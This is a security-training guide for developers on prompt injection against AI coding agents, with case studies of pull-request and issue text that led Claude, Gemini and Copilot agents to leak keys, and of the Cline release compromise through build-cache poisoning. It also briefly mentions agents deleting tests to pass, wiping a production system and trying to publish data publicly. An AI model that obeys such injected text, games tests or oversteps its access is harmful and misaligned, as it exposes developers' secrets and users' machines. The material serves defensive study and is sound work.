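# Security training for developers who use AI coding agents: injected pull requests, tools that change, hostile extensions and untrusted output

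## How coding agents read text, use tools and act with a developer's permissions

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and change code on a developer's behalf. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. The developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours, choosing at each step which file to open or which command to run. Strangers write much of what the agent reads, other companies supply some of its tools, and it acts with the access of the developer who started it. This combination creates a security problem that older programming tools had only in part.

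Developers who work this way need four lessons:

- A pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code, can carry instructions to the agent that reads it.
- A tool can change after a developer has approved it.
- An extension from a marketplace can be hostile from the day someone publishes it.
- An agent's output needs checking, however sure it sounds.

All four follow from how the software works, and one small request is enough to show why.

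### One request, from prompt to branch

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source project on GitHub, a website that hosts code. The project's files and their history make up a repository. Somebody files an issue (a bug report or a request) on the repository's page, and GitHub numbers it 123. The developer opens a coding agent and types "fix issue 123".

The developer's request reaches the model as part of a longer prompt. This prompt is assembled by the harness, the software that supplies the model's text, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. In Codex, according to InfoQ (2026), the prompt holds a system message with general rules, a list of tools, and an input that includes the request, project files and details of the local environment.

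Several people may therefore have written to the model before it looks at the issue. The vendor wrote the system message, and anyone whose changes were accepted into the project may have written its instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads as standing guidance. According to a guide to coding assistants from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, Codex reads one AGENTS.md from the developer's home directory, another from the top of the repository and a third from the current folder, and later files take precedence. If the developer copied the repository from a stranger, the stranger's guidance can take precedence over the developer's own.

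Some of the tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The model reads each tool's definition (its name, description and parameters) to decide when and how to use the tool. The server's operator writes that definition and may be able to change it after the developer has approved the tool. Security researchers call such a change a rug pull. The developer may also have installed a skill, a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a publisher wrote to teach an agent a task.

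When the model requests issue 123, the harness fetches it and adds it to the prompt. On a public repository, anyone with an account can file an issue. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* uses this same request as an example. The issue looks like a routine bug report, saying that a script fails and asking the reader to run it and share the output. The script sends details of the latest commit (the most recent saved change to the code) to an outside server, so an agent leaks them simply by trying to reproduce the bug. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

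To find the fault, the agent opens source files, a README and perhaps the documentation of a dependency (a library the project relies on). Past contributors wrote some of this text, and people the developer has never heard of wrote the rest. Then the agent runs the tests and reads their output. A program prints what its author chose or what its input contained, so command output can also include text that other people wrote. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the non-profit OWASP, lists error traces, logs, changelogs and web pages among the places where an attacker can plant instructions. Berkeley Lab also includes responses from other models. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent repeats this process, and each round can bring in more text.

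When the agent finishes, it saves its edits on a branch, a separate line of changes, and may open a pull request with a title, a description and the changed files. On a busy project, though, outside contributors write most pull requests, and another agent may be the first to read them, inside a CI workflow. A CI workflow is an automated job that runs when something happens in a repository. It may hold secrets, which are the tokens, keys and passwords a program uses to log in to other services. A malicious pull request can then reach an agent that has access to an organisation's secrets, with no developer present.

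Security people call each of these crossings a trust boundary, a point where text or control passes between parties that have no reason to trust each other fully. OWASP draws these boundaries between the agent and the developer, the repository's content, the MCP servers, the model's provider and the CI workflows. In the example, the developer wrote only three words of the text that crossed them.

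### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The developer wants the agent to treat the request as an order and the issue as information, but nothing in the model enforces that distinction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that this is because all the text ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the small units that a model processes, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

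The analogy with SQL injection helps up to a point. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL gets the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this because the program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the text only as a value, even if it is valid SQL.

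Language models do not separate instructions from data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever supplied that text. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C accepts that some of these measures make an attack harder, but they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks a complete fix may never come. He is even more wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.

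He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the author of issue 123 could do with direct access to the agent's tools, because that is the worst case.

The newest models resist injection far better than the models of 2025 did, at least on the vendors' evidence. Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, in which a second model checks actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with an automatic reviewer switched on and 19.03% with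 full access.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive, but the test was limited. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and delivered them through a browser integration rather than through issues in a repository. Even with 720 independent attempts, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and ten repeats of one scenario are hardly independent. In August 2026, Willison asked for more outside confirmation and doubted that any such check could catch a package whose ordinary-looking set-up instructions lead the agent to a second, malicious package. An attacker can also try many repositories and needs only one success. Better models help by making injection rarer, but a production password still needs some other protection.

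### Who approves the agent's actions

A permission prompt is a question the harness asks the developer before running a command the model has chosen. An auto-approval mode lets an agent run some or all commands without asking. Anthropic's documentation describes several permission modes for Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network access. Another mode accepts file edits in the working folder, auto mode hands the review to a second model, and a bypass mode skips nearly all checks. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default. Codex has a similar range, from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking for approval.

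A permission prompt would have given the developer with issue 123 a chance to notice that the "test script" contacts an unfamiliar server, but in practice people stop reading prompts when they are asked about everything. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

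Anthropic published these figures while promoting auto mode, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Developers may do better on real code. Still, the decline over a session looks like habit, and Gumbley and Ryan had already warned of "approval fatigue" in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*. The automatic reviewer is not a complete solution, since it let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic itself says that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

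### The lethal trifecta

Even if neither the model nor the person clicking "approve" is dependable, a developer can recognise the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for these situations. An attacker can steal data when one agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out.

On an ordinary laptop, the example meets all three parts of the test. The agent can open whatever the developer's account can open, which often includes configuration files with cloud keys. The issue the agent reads is untrusted content, and any command that reaches the network can send data out. In Codex's cloud service, the agent works without internet access by default, so the script from OpenAI's sample issue could not reach a server. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the harness also removes configured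 secrets before the agent starts. If the developer turns on unrestricted internet access, the leak is possible again.

An agent can leak data through channels other than web requests. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that GitHub's MCP server supplied the whole trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter of a guide to coding agents, describes how a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to collect data from private repositories and publish it in a pull request. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the leak, because the data left through GitHub.

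Willison considers the route for sending data out the easiest part for a developer to remove. Software Mansion agrees that a coding agent can hardly do without private data, but finds removing the route out "surprisingly impractical" because replies, links and tool calls can all carry data. Each seems right about a different set-up. A cloud container with its network off comes close to having no route out, whereas a laptop with half a dozen MCP servers has more routes than its owner could list. An agent restricted to a list of permitted domains falls in between. Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor defeated one such list in an Anthropic product because it included a service on which the attacker could also hold an account. A developer therefore has reason to ask who could receive data at each domain on a list.

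The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no secrets to leak can still delete files or write a weakness into the code, so Software Mansion counts "meaningful side effects" alongside outward communication.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. David C, drawing on an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, writes that when a language model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The stranger who filed issue 123 can read the public code and propose a change, so an agent working from the stranger's text should have roughly the same access. GitHub partly applies this principle to its Copilot cloud agent. Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and GitHub withholds everyone else's comments from it. The agent can push to only one branch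 and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. GitHub also strips hidden text from issues before the agent reads them, but that would not stop OpenAI's sample issue, where the harmful request is visible. On a laptop, developers have to limit the agent's access themselves, which is harder because, as Gumbley and Ryan point out, developers need elevated privileges. Berkeley Lab advises them to keep long-lived cloud keys out of the agent's reach and to issue a token for one repository instead of a whole organisation. Willison suggests that any credentials an agent can read should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

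Sandboxing means running the agent's commands inside limits that the operating system or a separate machine enforces. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. By default, on a developer's own machine, Codex commands can write only to the current workspace and have no network access, and a few sensitive folders inside the workspace stay read-only. Text in an issue cannot change these limits. Permission rules that match commands by name are weaker because, as Software Mansion notes, an agent barred from calling a particular network program can write a short script that does the same thing. But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can take anything in that container, including Codex's own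 credentials. A sandbox also doesn't affect the quality of the code the agent writes.

### Two reasons to distrust the output

A coding agent can produce bad output because it made a mistake or because someone manipulated it. Willison distinguishes between the two and worries more about manipulation.

Coding agents can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. OWASP describes agents that get a failing test suite to pass by deleting tests or weakening what they check. Software Mansion cites the case of Alexey Grigorev, whose agent ran an infrastructure command that wiped a production system. Some errors look like attacks from outside. Anthropic reports that after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

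Good tests have a fair chance of finding an agent's accidental mistakes, which may turn up anywhere. But an attacker who steers the agent can choose where to make a change, and will prefer a place nobody looks. OWASP warns that reviewers who concentrate on the requested fix overlook edits to lockfiles (the lists of exact dependency versions) and CI configuration. Asking the agent whether its work is sound does little against steering, because the model has the attacker's text in its prompt when it answers.

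The cautious course is to treat everything an agent produces as untrusted output and check it before anyone runs, merges or relies on it. The check must be out of reach of both the agent and the author of the issue, such as a test that a person wrote beforehand, a security scanner, or a colleague who reads every changed file. For issue 123, the developer also has to read the log of the agent's commands, because if the agent ran the script, the commit has already gone to the stranger's server and the finished branch may show no trace of it.

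## Pull request titles that made reviewing agents publish their keys

In many projects, an agent starts automatically in a CI workflow as soon as a stranger opens a pull request or files an issue. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that he could make such agents publish the keys they run on, in one case using only the title of a pull request. Working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he confirmed the attack against two more agents. He described all three cases in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (April 2026). The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the usual term for the server from which an attacker directs hijacked machines. Guan needed no such server, because he wrote his instructions on GitHub and the agents posted the keys there, where he could read them.

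### Which events start a workflow, and which secrets it gets

GitHub runs CI workflows through GitHub Actions, and a file in the repository lists the events that start each workflow. The `pull_request` event occurs when someone opens or updates a pull request, `issues` when someone files an issue, and `issue_comment` when someone comments on one. On a public repository, strangers can cause all of these. Many agents start on such events, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text aimed at agents on GitHub. An attacker can therefore start the agent directly, which Guan sees as the main difference from older forms of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker has to wait for someone to point an AI system at the planted text.

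Whether the agent has secrets an attacker could steal depends partly on which event starts the workflow. Outside contributors usually cannot write to a project's repository, so they propose changes from their own copy, called a fork. Some of them may be hostile, so when a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through `pull_request`, GitHub withholds the repository's secrets by default, as *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes. A workflow that uses `pull_request_target` does get the secrets, because that event is meant for jobs that need the main repository's access, such as labeling an outside contributor's pull request.

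A reviewing agent needs a key from its model's provider. A maintainer who wants automatic reviews of outside contributions therefore has a strong reason to choose `pull_request_target`, which puts the contributor's text and the project's secrets in the same job.

The default limits Guan's pull request attack, because a workflow that runs on plain `pull_request` has no key to leak when a stranger opens the pull request. Guan writes that some repositories do supply secrets, but he doesn't estimate how many. The default doesn't cover issues, which don't come from forks, so a workflow that starts when a stranger files an issue runs with whatever secrets the maintainers gave it.

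### Three agents and their keys

The three attacks differ in who started the agent and where the keys came out.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the agent | An outsider opened a pull request | An outsider filed an issue and commented on it | A maintainer assigned an outsider's issue to Copilot |
| Text that carried the attack | The pull request's title | The issue's title and comments | A hidden comment in the issue's body |
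| Credentials that leaked | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Gemini API key | Two GitHub tokens, a Copilot token and a one-time job credential |
| Where they came out | A comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log | A public comment on the issue | A file in the pull request that Copilot opened |

Anthropic wrote Claude Code Security Review, a GitHub action (a ready-made workflow component) that has Claude look for vulnerabilities in pull requests. The action's code copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, alongside Anthropic's own instructions. Guan wrote a title that seemed to end partway through, followed by instructions for the model.

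Those orders worked because of two choices in the harness. It set no limit on Claude's tools, so Claude could run shell commands, and it let those commands inherit every environment variable of the workflow. (Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and they often hold keys.) Claude ran the commands and reported the result as a security finding, which the action then posted as a comment. At first Guan had Claude return only harmless details of the machine. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic responded to Guan's report in October 2025 by asking whether the method could also expose keys and tokens, and he showed that it could.

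Google's Gemini CLI Action helps maintainers handle issues, and its prompt includes the issue's title, body and comments. Guan and his colleagues wrote comments that imitated a section of trusted content from the people running the workflow. Gemini followed the comments despite its safety instructions and publicly posted its own API key.

The attack on GitHub Copilot Agent required a maintainer to assign an issue to Copilot. Guan put his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides when it displays an issue. The visible text was an innocent request that a maintainer might well assign. GitHub's rule about who may start Copilot did not stop the attack, because the maintainer started the agent and the stranger only supplied the text. GitHub's several runtime protections around the agent did not prevent the leak either. Either GitHub introduced its filter for hidden text after Guan's test,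 or the filter missed his comment.

Guan demonstrated what an attacker could do but reports no theft from a real project. Newer models may refuse more of these requests. In *GitInject* (2026), a set of attacks on working pipelines, attempts to obtain a token through an issue failed against the Claude and Gemini workflows. But a refusal depends on the model's judgement each time, and the keys were still accessible from the shell.

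### What the vendors paid, changed and announced

Anthropic first rated the flaw in its action 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity, and later raised the score to 9.4. Both scores count as critical. Anthropic paid Guan $100, and Google paid him $1,337. GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had intended to keep those credentials from the agent's commands. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026.

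Lyons reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or obtained a CVE for these flaws. A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which security scanners use to warn people that they are running a faulty version. Guan told her he knew for sure that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Pinning is normally a good habit because it stops a component from changing unnoticed, but it also blocks fixes, so a team that has pinned an old version relies on advisories to learn that it should update.

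SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the vendors confirmed the findings, but Anthropic and GitHub did not regard the underlying weakness as an ordinary bug. Anthropic said its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, Anthropic tells maintainers to use the action only on trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any external contributor. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of Copilot's architecture.

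Anthropic's position is consistent, and a maintainer who had read the documentation would have known about the risk. But Anthropic advises against using the product on pull requests from people the maintainers don't know, which is where a security reviewer is most useful.

The repairs were narrow. Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to read the keys, but other commands can reveal the same information. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should therefore still work in principle with different text, though he had not tried a full bypass after the repair. Google left Gemini's tools as they were and added warnings to the system message, but these are only more text in the same prompt. GitHub told Guan it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's March 2026 plans for Actions included more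 narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

### The same pattern before and after April

Rein Daelman described this pattern before Guan did, in *PromptPwnd*, written for the security company Aikido in 2025. A workflow puts a stranger's text into a prompt, the agent takes it as an instruction, and the agent has the tools and tokens to carry it out.

Daelman's main example was the workflow that Google used to sort issues in its own Gemini CLI repository. Its programmers had sensibly passed each issue's title and body as environment variables, which prevents an older attack in which a stranger's text runs as a command. But the model still read the text. Daelman wrote an issue with a passage that looked like an extra part of the project's instruction file, and Gemini replaced the body of the issue with secrets from the workflow. He worked in a private copy of the repository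 with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

Daelman also listed settings that create the same risk with other agents. Claude Code Action is Anthropic's general-purpose action for GitHub, separate from the security reviewer that Guan attacked. By default it runs only for people with write access, but a maintainer can use `allowed_non_write_users` to open it to everyone. In Daelman's tests this almost always made it possible to leak a privileged token, even when Claude fetched the stranger's text with a tool instead of the workflow copying it into the prompt. OpenAI's action for Codex has a similar setting, `allow-users`, but a maintainer would also have to weaken a second protection. Any maintainer can easily check these settings. Aikido, which sells a scanner for these problems, says they affect at least five Fortune 500 companies but doesn't name them.

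*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in the default protection in Claude Code Action. The action checked whether the person who started it had write access, but it let through every GitHub App, which is an identity for a program. Its developers seem to have assumed that a repository's administrators had installed any App that appeared there. But anyone can create an App and use it to open an issue on any public repository. One of the action's two modes also checked that a human was involved, but the other did not.

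A stranger who got past the check could try to steer Claude into revealing the workflow's secrets. The most valuable were the credentials with which the workflow proves its identity to Anthropic's servers. In return for that proof, the servers issue a token that can change the repository's code. Anthropic ran a workflow of this kind in the repository that holds the action itself, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it. (A project that had pinned one exact version of the action's code would have been safe from that change, so pinning can help as well as hurt.)

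RyotaK found a second problem in an example workflow that Anthropic offered for sorting new issues, which many maintainers had copied. The workflow used `allowed_non_write_users` to admit everyone, because strangers file many of the issues on a public project. By default, it also published a summary of Claude's work on a public page, which could expose secrets. An attacker could use this to obtain a token that only had permission to edit issues. With that token, the attacker could alter an issue that a trusted person had just written, before Claude read it in a more powerful workflow.

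Anthropic fixed the permission check in January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it. Fixing the second problem took several rounds between February and April, as new bypasses appeared. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts, and removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Claude runs. RyotaK lists the flaws as fixed from version 1.0.94. Anthropic rated their severity 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses. *Clinejection* describes a similar mistake in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent, which someone exploited on 17 February.

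RyotaK still advises against opening Claude Code Action to people without write access. He says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Microsoft (2026) also reported in June that Claude Code Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in a public repository led GitHub's new Agentic Workflows to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories.

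In August 2026, the security company Novee presented findings against Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running their default configurations. It is therefore difficult to blame the flaws on careless customers.

Elad Meged of Novee told Help Net Security, for *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), that the vulnerabilities lay in the harness and that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism". One part of a harness approves a command because it looks safe and another publishes the output by default, so a secret can leak even though each decision is reasonable on its own.

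His findings partly support him. Google's harness failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had configured, which is an ordinary programming error that Google could correct without making Gemini any better at recognising an attack. This time Google published an advisory, with the maximum severity of 10.0. In OpenAI's case, one stage of a workflow could leave files in a shared folder, and the next stage treated them as trusted. The permission flaw that RyotaK found was also an ordinary error with a routine fix.

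Repairing one error at a time has not made these systems secure, though. Meged reported several rounds of findings to Anthropic, which closed each hole and paid for each report. He says the repairs were careful, but he learned from each one where to look next, and in the last round he recovered secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing anything or leaving a log entry. This is Meged's own account, and Novee earns its money from such tests, but it agrees with RyotaK's experience of Anthropic's software. As long as one process handles both strangers' text and valuable secrets, its developers have to find every route between them.

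### What a maintainer could have seen and done

A maintainer who looked at Guan's pull request would easily have recognised that its title gave orders to an AI system, but the workflow starts at once and the agent has probably finished by the time anyone looks. Requiring approval for external contributors, as Anthropic advises, would have helped because a person would have read the pull request before the agent did. A maintainer who relies on that setting should test that it also holds back workflows that start on `pull_request_target`. The setting applies to pull requests, so it would not have stopped the attack on Gemini, which came through an issue.

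In the Copilot case, the instructions were not visible on the issue page, but a maintainer could have found them by reading the issue's source text before assigning the issue. Few people will do this every time, so filtering out hidden comments is better than relying on maintainers to check.

A pull request can look normal even after an agent has leaked a key. The key can appear in the workflow's log, which Guan says ordinary users rarely read, and Lyons notes that an attacker could restore an innocent title and delete the agent's comment. If a maintainer suspects a leak, the safe response is to cancel the exposed keys and issue new ones.

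Developers can do more before an attack by checking their workflow files for any agent that a stranger can trigger, then listing the secrets and tools it has. Guan recommends an allowlist, which permits only named tools, because a blocklist like Anthropic's misses whatever its author didn't think of. An agent that only comments on code doesn't need a general shell, and one that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can write to the repository. Daelman adds that GitHub can restrict a token to certain network addresses, which makes a stolen one less useful.

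Removing the agent's tools does not always prevent an attack. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions, separates attacks that work through the agent's tools from attacks that work through its answer. In the second kind, a later workflow step puts the agent's answer into a script, so a stranger who can influence the answer may be able to influence the script. The maintainer has to treat the answer as untrusted output, for instance by making the script accept only a label from a fixed list.

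The model provider's key is the hardest secret to remove because the agent needs it to run. The harness can keep the key out of the environment of the agent's commands, as Anthropic eventually did, but several of these attacks got past similar protections. Giving each workflow its own key with a low spending limit at least reduces the damage if a key is stolen.

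## An issue title that led to a malicious release of Cline

Guan's attacks ended with a leaked key. In February 2026, somebody used a key leaked from the open-source coding agent Cline to publish a release that installed unwanted software on users' machines. The leak probably began with an issue title.

Developers can install Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI, which they download from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the weakness in Cline's workflows in December 2025 and described it in *Clinejection*. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account, published a week after the malicious release.

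### From the first report to the withdrawal

Most of the dates below come from these two accounts. The entry for 28 January comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) and is based on a deleted issue that Bargury recovered from an archive of GitHub's public activity. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds a workflow in which Claude sorts new issues |
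| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives nothing but a ticket number |
| 28 January | An account named glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", files an issue whose title contains instructions for Claude |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several of Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
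| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and begins replacing its publishing tokens |
| 10 February | Someone emails Khan anonymously, claiming to hold Cline tokens that still work, and Khan warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI, using a token that Cline had failed to revoke |
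| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated; it also revokes the token that day |

Cline acted quickly once Khan went public, but that was 39 days after his first report. The hostile issue arrived 27 days after that report, so a prompt response would have fixed the vulnerability in time. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

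### What the release did, and to how many people

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release in one file. According to Rizwan, the attacker raised the version number and added a script that npm runs after installing the package. The script installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's machine. The Cline program was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous release.

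Two security companies disagreed about how dangerous the malicious release was. StepSecurity's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) called OpenClaw a persistent foothold because it can run a background service that survives a restart and accepts commands. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) found that the release neither installed nor started that service, and said users did not need to replace their passwords and keys. Plate's assessment fits the script better, because the script only installed the package. Likhith also pointed to a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script fetched the latest version, which should have included the fix.

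The known harm was therefore a powerful, unwanted program that sat idle unless someone started it. Rizwan says nobody accessed any user data. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately. Cline rated the incident low in severity, but Bargury objected. The rating is fair for what this script did, but the attacker could have published one that stole credentials.

Nobody has published a count of the people affected. Most reports repeat Likhith's figure of approximately 4,000 downloads in eight hours, but one person can download a package several times, and automated builds and security scanners download packages too. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reported the figure as "roughly 4,000 developer systems", but the number of systems can't be inferred from the number of downloads.

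The figure is at least plausible as a count of downloads. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline for the 30 days up to the incident, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script did run on some machines.

### From the title to the users' machines

**The agent reads the title.** Cline's workflow ran whenever someone filed an issue. The maintainers had used `allowed_non_write_users`, the setting Daelman warned about, to let anyone with a GitHub account trigger it. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude a shell. Khan's *Clinejection* describes a title that imitated a technical message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's own repository but could lead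 to a stranger's fork. npm can run a package's scripts during installation, so the stranger's code would run before Claude could inspect it.

Removing the triage agent's shell and file-writing tools would have stopped this attack. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Rizwan now agrees, and compares Cline's set-up to giving every GitHub user shell access.

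The job's GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but could not change the code, and the only other secret the job held was the Anthropic key. A maintainer who checked only these secrets would have found little to worry about. The greater danger came from something the job shared with a more powerful workflow.

**The attacker poisons the build cache.** A build cache stores files from one run of a workflow, such as downloaded dependencies, so that later runs can reuse them. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if the workflow was never meant to use a cache. In build-cache poisoning, an attacker puts harmful files in the cache for a more privileged workflow to load.

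GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025 it has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then store new ones under the same names. Cline's nightly release workflow looked up its dependencies by a name calculated from the project's lockfile. Its developers intended this to ensure an exact match, but a name that identifies the list of dependencies doesn't show who stored the files.

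Khan proposes keeping caches out of any workflow that holds publishing credentials, although this makes each build a few minutes longer. Cline's production release workflow already ran without a cache, and Cline has since removed the cache from its nightly release workflow too.

**The nightly workflow exposes the publishing tokens.** Code from the poisoned cache would run in a job that held tokens for npm and for two marketplaces for editor extensions. Cline kept separate tokens for its nightly versions, but they could also publish production releases. The marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. A maintainer had to approve each production release, but someone with a token could bypass Cline's workflow by publishing from their own computer.

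Khan suggests publishing nightly versions under a different package name and publisher, with tokens that work only there. Another control is trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. Someone who controlled that workflow might still publish while it ran, but would have no token to use two weeks later.

Cline had eight days between Khan's disclosure and the malicious release to cancel the npm token, but its staff deleted the wrong one. They then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. The anonymous email that Khan had passed on was right about npm, at least. Testing whether the old token still worked would have revealed the mistake, and Rizwan says Cline now does this.

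The registry could also have rejected the release. As Plate points out, npm recommends that projects using trusted publishing disable publishing with ordinary tokens, which Cline seems not to have done.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step of the attack, using a copy of Cline's repository and his own Anthropic key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted installation in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and his experience with the same cache technique elsewhere. In a later statement quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stressed that he had run his test on a copy.

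Someone else attacked the real repository. On 28 January, the account glthub-actions used an issue title that closely resembled Khan's test titles, 12 days before Khan published his findings. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, an earlier note by Bargury, attributes the resemblance to Khan's test copy being public. Khan confirmed that it was public and denied that the account was his. The attacker probably learned how to exploit the weakness from Khan's tests.

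Three days after the hostile issue, the nightly jobs began to fail. In the failed jobs, a routine clean-up step had ended without printing anything, which Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a public tool he had written to demonstrate cache poisoning. That step almost never ends silently otherwise. The failures are good evidence that someone poisoned the cache, and the release of 17 February proves that someone had the npm token.

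The evidence doesn't show that these were all the work of one person. Nobody has published a log showing that Claude followed the instruction in the title, and Bargury could not recover the script that the title led to. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious route but leaves open whether it was used. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do with the workflow and attributes the release only to "a third party".

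Bargury, who made his reconstruction with an AI tool, states with high confidence that whoever filed the issue also published the release. His working notes from the previous day, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rate that link as low confidence because he had no direct evidence for it, and his published report contains none either. The Hacker News described the culprit as unknown but called Khan's chain "exactly what happened". The chain is the best explanation available, but the step from the poisoned cache to the stolen token is still an inference.

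The motive is also unknown. Bargury found that the same account had probed a New Relic test repository the day before, and he believes the account's owner is a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. Plate thought the release had "more the character of a prank".

### Why reading the issue would not have protected users

Someone who installed version 2.3.0 had no reason to look through Cline's issues. If they had, they would probably have found nothing, because the account closed its issue within about five minutes and renamed it "user error". The issue later disappeared from GitHub. It was 20 days old by the time of the release and contained nothing about one.

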